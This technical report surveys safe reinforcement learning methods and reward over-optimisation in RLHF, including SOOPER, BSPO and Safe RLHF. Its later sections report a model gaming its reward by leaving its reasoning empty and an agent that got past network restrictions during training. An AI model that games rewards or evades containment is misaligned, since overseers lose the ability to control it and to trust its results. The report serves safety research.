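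SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this kind of reasoning with a statistical model that predicts the results of untested settings. Wendl and colleagues note that such methods have worked on real systems but handle only a few parameters and usually ignore how one action changes the next state. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to continuous decision problems using Lyapunov stability, a way of proving that a system will not drift away from a safe region. According to Wendl and colleagues, this method required someone to reset the system at every time step and divided the state space into a grid to compute the safe set.

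DOPE (2022) combined optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, but only for problems small enough to fit in a table. ActSafe (2025) guarantees safety and the optimality of its final policy, but it first explores without regard to reward, so it may perform poorly during learning. Wendl and colleagues compare these methods with SAILR (2021), which hands control to a backup policy and trains the learner as if the episode ended there. SAILR's performance guarantee depends on these handovers becoming rare, and they point out that the theory gives no conditions under which this happens.

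### SOOPER's switching rule

Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER to learn the task while enlarging the safe set. It starts with a cautious policy, which designers can train offline on recorded data or in a simulator, adding a penalty where the data or simulator may be unreliable.

SOOPER also learns a world model from everything the agent has done so far. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state μ with uncertainty σ. Any model whose predictions stay within βσ of μ counts as plausible, where β sets the width of the range. If the model predicts that a car will be 2.0 metres from an obstacle, with σ = 0.1 and β = 2, plausible models predict a distance between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as σ.

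Before each action, the agent estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. Ideally, this would be the highest expected cost in any plausible model, but searching through all of them is intractable. SOOPER instead uses the main prediction and charges an extra cost of λσ at every step. This produces a pessimistic estimate Q_c(s, a), and the learning policy may act at step t only if

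cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(s, a) < d

where the cost so far is also discounted. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

Suppose the budget d is 5 and the cost so far is 3. With γ = 0.99, the discount γᵗ is 0.6 after about 51 steps. Three possible actions then give these results:

| Estimated cost to come | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6 | Learning policy |
| 2.5 | 3 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 4.5 | Learning policy |
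| 8 | 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.8 | Cautious policy |

An action is allowed if its estimated future cost is below 2/0.6, or about 3.3. An agent that had incurred no cost could accept an estimate of up to 8.3 at the same step, so the learning policy can use budget that the cautious policy would leave unused.

SOOPER checks whether it would still be safe to hand over control after one more action. Failure-Aware RL instead predicts what will happen if the task policy continues. Suppose a car is two seconds from hitting a wall and needs half a second to stop. A switch that predicts two seconds ahead intervenes at once, whereas SOOPER can leave the learning policy in control until just before the last safe moment to brake. This gives the learning policy more freedom, but safety then depends on the fallback policy working when it is needed.

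Once the cautious policy takes over, it keeps control for the rest of the episode. The safety proof depends on this because the estimate covers the cost of following the cautious policy to the end. In Recovery RL, the task policy can regain control after a single step.

The budget also limits an average over random outcomes, so a single episode can exceed it even when the rule works as intended. For example, the estimate of 2.5 in the table might be the average of two equally likely outcomes, 0 and 5. If the outcome is 5, the episode's total cost is 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6, which is over the budget.

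### Learning to do without the fallback

If the cautious policy kept taking over, the agent would stay safe but hardly improve on it. SOOPER discourages this when it trains the learning policy in the world model. Whenever the switching rule would trigger, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that state onwards.

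Suppose a shortcut would earn 10 but triggers the switch to the cautious policy at a point where that policy could earn only 4 more. The simulated agent receives 4, plus whatever it earned on the way. If a longer route earns 7 without triggering the switch, the agent learns to take it. If every alternative earns less than 4, the agent learns to hand over control. The cost limit is already part of the rule for ending episodes, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the simulated problem without a Lagrange multiplier. SAILR also ends episodes at an intervention, but the designer has to choose the final reward by hand.

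Wendl and colleagues tested a version of SOOPER without these early endings on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a race car. That agent kept incurring high costs because it couldn't learn from its training when the fallback policy would intervene. With the early endings, costs fell and the fallback policy took over less and less often.

In another test, they kept the switching rule but trained the learning policy with an existing algorithm for constrained problems. The agent stayed safe on all tasks, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward than SOOPER. The switching rule therefore seems to keep the agent safe, and the early endings seem to account for much of SOOPER's reward.

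### One bonus for exploring and expanding

The learning policy also receives a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty σ. The data gathered by pursuing this bonus also make more actions available, unlike data from a count-based bonus, because lower uncertainty shrinks the safety margin.

With the same budget of 5, cost so far of 3 and discount of 0.6, an action with a predicted future cost of 2 and an uncertainty margin of 2 has a total of 3 + 0.6 × (2 + 2) = 5.4. This exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. If new data halve the margin, the total falls to 4.8 and the action is allowed, so the safe set grows even though the predicted cost is unchanged. Earlier methods usually enlarged the safe set first and pursued reward afterwards, while SOOPER does both with a single bonus.

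The agent has to shrink the margin without taking the blocked action, so it needs to learn from similar states and actions. Suppose the cautious policy always takes A at the junction. The record has too few trips on B or C to show that either meets the 5% limit, so the switch blocks both. If the robot can't learn anything about B or C from trips on A, it will take A forever, however large the bonus. The method is better suited to problems such as driving, where the agent can learn something about braking at one speed from braking at a slightly lower speed.

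The proof also requires the cautious policy to be random, with at least a little probability on the whole range of permitted actions. Following it then provides some data about actions that the switch blocks for the learning policy. Because the cautious policy sometimes takes these actions, it has to meet the cost limit with them included.

### The two theorems

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof starts from the fact that the cautious policy can complete the episode within the limit. Each time the learning policy's action passes the test, the total includes the cost of handing over at the next step, so a handover then would still keep the expected cost within the limit.

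This argument mainly assumes that the cautious policy already meets the limit in every model that was plausible before training, and that the world model is *calibrated*, meaning that the true environment stays within the plausible range for all states and actions. If a patch of ice makes a car slide further than any plausible model predicts, the theorem no longer applies. The cautious policy must also accumulate no more cost than the best permitted policy from any state, including states that only the learning policy would reach, such as driving fast towards an obstacle.

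The proof also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that there are limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and that the dynamics are smooth enough for the model to generalise from limited data. The designer has to know these limits in advance.

The theoretical value of λ can be very large. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state variables, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, the formula gives λ = 5,940 (taking the constant that describes the model's smoothness to be at most 1). A model uncertainty of 0.0001 at every step would then add about 59 to the estimated cost, so with a budget of 5 the learning policy would never act. In the deep version of SOOPER, the designer sets λ. On the pole task, larger values made the agent more reliably safe without much loss of reward. There is also no proof that the neural networks' disagreement is calibrated, so the theorem does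 not certify the trained robots.

The second theorem covers regret, measured here against the best policy that meets the limit. Over N episodes, total regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N

apart from a constant. Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment from that many episodes. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound is useful only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics. It also assumes that the best policy stays strictly below the cost limit. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the final policy, whereas this one limits the total loss during training as well.

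### From simulated tasks to a race car

In the main simulations, Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies in one version of each task and then changed the physics, for example by altering the length of a pole. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems on five tasks, using five seeds and the same starting policies. They measured cost as an average over 128 trajectories and reported the highest value from any point in training, so long safe periods couldn't lower the figure. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on every task. On each task, its final reward matched or exceeded that of any other method that met the limit.

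SOOPER also stayed within the limit when controlling the pole from camera images. In a Safety Gym navigation task, its cautious policy was learned entirely from 2 million recorded transitions. SOOPER improved on that policy and outperformed the other methods without exceeding the limit.

The physical test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The controller acted 60 times a second and had to handle delays in both steering and position measurements. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. Over five seeds, SOOPER earned roughly twice that policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The cost of a collision rose with the car's speed, so the limit allowed gentle contact more readily than a crash.

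A second version started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car, about ten minutes of driving. It also improved while staying within the limit. The simulator-trained policy had collected those data, so a reasonable policy for the car already existed before the offline training began.

A fallback policy that makes progress on the task as well as keeping the agent safe can help the agent learn. When the researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, agents that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. An agent that began with the cautious policy and used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

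SOOPER also reached good final policies from three starting policies with different degrees of caution. It stayed within the limit when random disturbances changed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. All these starting policies were safe in the new conditions, so the tests do not show how SOOPER behaves when its central assumption fails.

Like the fixed-length version of conservative exploration, SOOPER learns in episodes and needs a reset after each one. Wendl and colleagues name two open problems: learning from a single uninterrupted run and limiting the probability of entering particular dangerous states.

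## Language models: training near a reference model

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has the same weakness as the junction robot's critic, in that it scores any answer, however unlike the ones people compared.

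SOOPER can hand control to a cautious policy, but a language model usually has no safer policy to finish its answer. Designers instead keep the model close to a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning began. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the usual objective, which in this report's notation is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

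Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The last policy and the reference model

Many training runs also limit each update relative to the last policy. PPO does this by clipping. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ between the token's new probability and its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and then maximises

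min{ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A }

where A is the token's advantage and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, set ε to 0.2. The learner then gains nothing by making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely in one round. Clipping is a cheap substitute for a trust region.

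Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous round's policy. Because that starting point changes every round, many small steps can add up to a large change, as with a trust region. The reference model stays fixed, so only the penalty for moving away from it restrains the total change.

Clipping also treats each token separately. If all 200 tokens of an answer become 5% more likely, every ratio is well within the limit, yet the whole answer is about 17,000 times as likely as before. The KL penalty adds up the logarithms of the ratios, which total 9.8 here. With β = 0.1, the penalty would lower this answer's reward by about one point.

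### The best policy under a KL penalty

For fixed scores, the objective has an exact solution, the same formula that described ANCHOR's penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula shows that, for each prompt, the objective for any policy π equals

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

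The next table treats the junction's routes A, B and C as three answers to a prompt, with the critic's estimates of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 as rewards. The last column uses assumed true values of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, so the critic's estimate is wrong only for C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95% | 4% | 1% | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| β = 1 | 87% | 6% | 7% | 1.17 | 1.00 |
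| β = 0.25 | 3% | 1% | 96% | 2.92 | 0.52 |

With β = 1, the untested answer C gets about 7% of the probability and does little damage. With β = 0.25, it gets about 96%, and the true reward halves while the predicted reward almost triples.

No positive β protects against every error in the predicted reward. C becomes more likely than A when C's predicted reward exceeds 1 + β ln 95, which is 5.6 for β = 1 and 2.1 for β = 0.25. The trained model gives an answer zero probability only if the reference model does, and language models give almost every token some probability.

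### Reward over-optimisation

The table shows *reward over-optimisation*, in which the measured reward rises while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3-generation models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained the language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

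The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted

gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. By this formula, the score peaks and then returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxies allowed higher peaks. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

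In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between the two and had the same effect as stopping early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues therefore set β to zero in their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. They add that PPO's implicit penalty for moving away from a recent policy also slows the drift from the initial one. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit one, but they did not know why.

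The coefficients come from old models, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the 2022 study the closest earlier empirical work, but notes that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

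### When reward errors have heavy tails

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference model and still receive a very different reward. Kwa and colleagues show that whether this happens depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

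Suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t² for large t. A policy could raise the share of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred, which adds at least 10 to the average score with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Raising the share of answers scoring above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.00015. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the share above 1,000 to one in a hundred would need a divergence of about 5,000.

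If those extreme scores are errors, the policy may earn a huge reward yet be no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty can make the true value arbitrarily high.

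Their tests suggest that the reward models of the time were light-tailed. The 7-billion-parameter Starling model scored 16,000 answers written by a chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of them in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

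The theorem shows only that a bad policy with low divergence exists. Training may not find such a policy, and a bounded reward would rule it out. The hopeful result assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards.

### A support constraint for answers

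A KL penalty penalises moves away from the reference model whether or not the reward model can score the new answers reliably. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), by Dai and colleagues, instead bases its constraint on the reward model's training data. As in BCQ, the learner may choose freely among actions that the data support.

In behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), Dai and colleagues use a reward model that both scores answers and estimates how likely each token would be in the reward model's training data. A token counts as supported if that probability is above 0.0001. After an unsupported token, BSPO sets the critic's target to −15, below any value the critic should otherwise give. Targets for supported tokens follow the usual formula. Dai and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities and values are exact, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that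 uses only supported tokens.

To check whether support matters, they collected answers from ordinary PPO runs and compared each with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. In three runs, the proxy reward model agreed with a gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the answers contained only supported tokens. For unsupported answers, agreement fell to between 58% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

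The main experiments used proxy models in three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With BSPO, proxy and gold scores both kept rising. Most of the other methods over-optimised, including ensembles of four reward models, which can all score the same unfamiliar answer too highly. PPO with a KL penalty began to over-optimise at a distance from the initial policy that BSPO passed without over-optimising.

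A further test used GPT-4o in place of the gold model, as a stand-in for human judges. The table gives win rates against the initial model at two points in training.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Only BSPO continued to improve. However, this comparison did not include PPO with a KL penalty, the usual method, so the evidence that BSPO beats it comes from the synthetic setting.

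At the junction, BSPO would reject C if C's estimated probability in the data were below the threshold, however high its predicted reward. But if the estimate were 0.01, a hundred times the threshold, the policy could learn to choose C every time. Thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked well in the experiments, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. BSPO tests each token separately, so every token in an answer could pass even if the whole answer were unlike anything in the data. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may have learned people's preferences wrongly and that some prompts may have no supported answer.

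### Safe RLHF: a separate limit on harm

These methods guard against errors in the reward, but they do not help if people prefer a harmful answer because it is complete and well written. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a separate signal for harm, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. A cost score above zero meant that an answer was harmful.

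The original goal was a cost of at most zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so the team limited the average:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. With d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 would just meet the limit, although one answer in ten is harmful. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also uses a KL divergence, separate from the cost limit, to keep the policy near the reference model.

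The team put Alpaca-7B, an open model, through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Raters also found the final model more helpful. The team tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier.

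The 2.45% comes from single-turn tests of the finished model on the team's own prompts, so it does not measure violations during training. The training data included harmful answers, but as long as the model could only write text, they reached nobody but the crowdworkers. The limit also depends on the cost model. A version trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, so a policy could meet the limit and still give some harmful answers.

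Later methods extend the multiplier scheme or enforce the cost limit differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the scheme to models that also take images, and Certifiable Safe RLHF replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) introduces LARA, which balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights. The paper also describes several other methods. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the limit holds. For example, if 100 sampled answers have an average cost of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, the average meets a limit of zero, but the 95% upper bound of about 0.11 does not. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a model with a low average cost is less likely to pass if some of its answers have very high costs. SafeDPO (2025) turns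 the constrained problem into supervised learning.

### Why some reasoning models train without the penalty

Models that solve mathematics problems often train on a reward that a program computes by checking the answer. In *DAPO* (2025), an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. At the junction, such a check would replace the guess of 3.0 for C with a measured result, which removes one of the main reasons for staying near the reference model. The reward is also bounded, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. *DAPO* drops the penalty because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length.

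The penalty can also limit learning. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run with β = 0.001. In its second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference model was almost zero, and scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition stopped improving much. The team trained its released models with β = 0. Even a small β can have a large effect because the answers in this kind of training are long. A divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 1,000 over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.001, that reduces the reward by one point, which is half the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer in DAPO.

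Other teams' results are mixed. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero found the penalty unnecessary and that it limited how long answers grew. Several other projects also did well without it, but Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and still improved substantially. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that the penalty made only small differences on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

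The clearest side effect of removing the penalty is instability. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers suggest that their type of task may be responsible. The model also exploited its reward by leaving its reasoning section empty, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it sometimes earned that reward by adding more empty sections. Checking the final answer with a program removes one source of error, but any other part of the reward can still be wrong.

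These comparisons mostly measure accuracy, answer length and stability, so they are weak evidence on whether a model trained without the penalty loses other learned behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests. Self-Aligned Reward describes the penalty as critical to preserving the base model's capabilities, but small differences on reasoning tests do not show how much of those capabilities a model loses without it.

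### Constraints on outputs and constraints on conduct

A model that can run commands acts on the world while it is still training, so an output can do harm before any reward model scores it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during a training run in September 2026, and the company stopped the run. OpenAI said the reward signal already penalised the behaviour. Such a penalty makes an action less likely after later updates, but it does not block the agent's first attempt.

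The KL penalty, clipping and BSPO's support rule depend only on the probabilities of tokens, and a harmful command can consist of ordinary tokens. If the reference model takes a forbidden action in one task out of 1,000, an identical policy has a KL divergence of zero from it and still takes that action about 1,000 times in a million training tasks.

Safe RLHF comes closer to limiting conduct because its cost model scores the content of an answer. But it scores only text, and the limit applies to the average cost. A designer could use the same Lagrange multiplier with costs measured in the training environment, such as a cost for each attempt to reach a forbidden system. This would limit conduct, as in the robot tasks, though violations could still occur while the cost model and the multiplier were still adjusting.

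Stopping a particular action requires checking it before it takes effect. The filter in Conservative Safety Critics and the switches in Recovery RL and SOOPER do this, but they all depend on a learned estimate of risk. A network restriction needs no such estimate and applies whatever the policy has learned, but its protection depends on having no gap that the agent can find.
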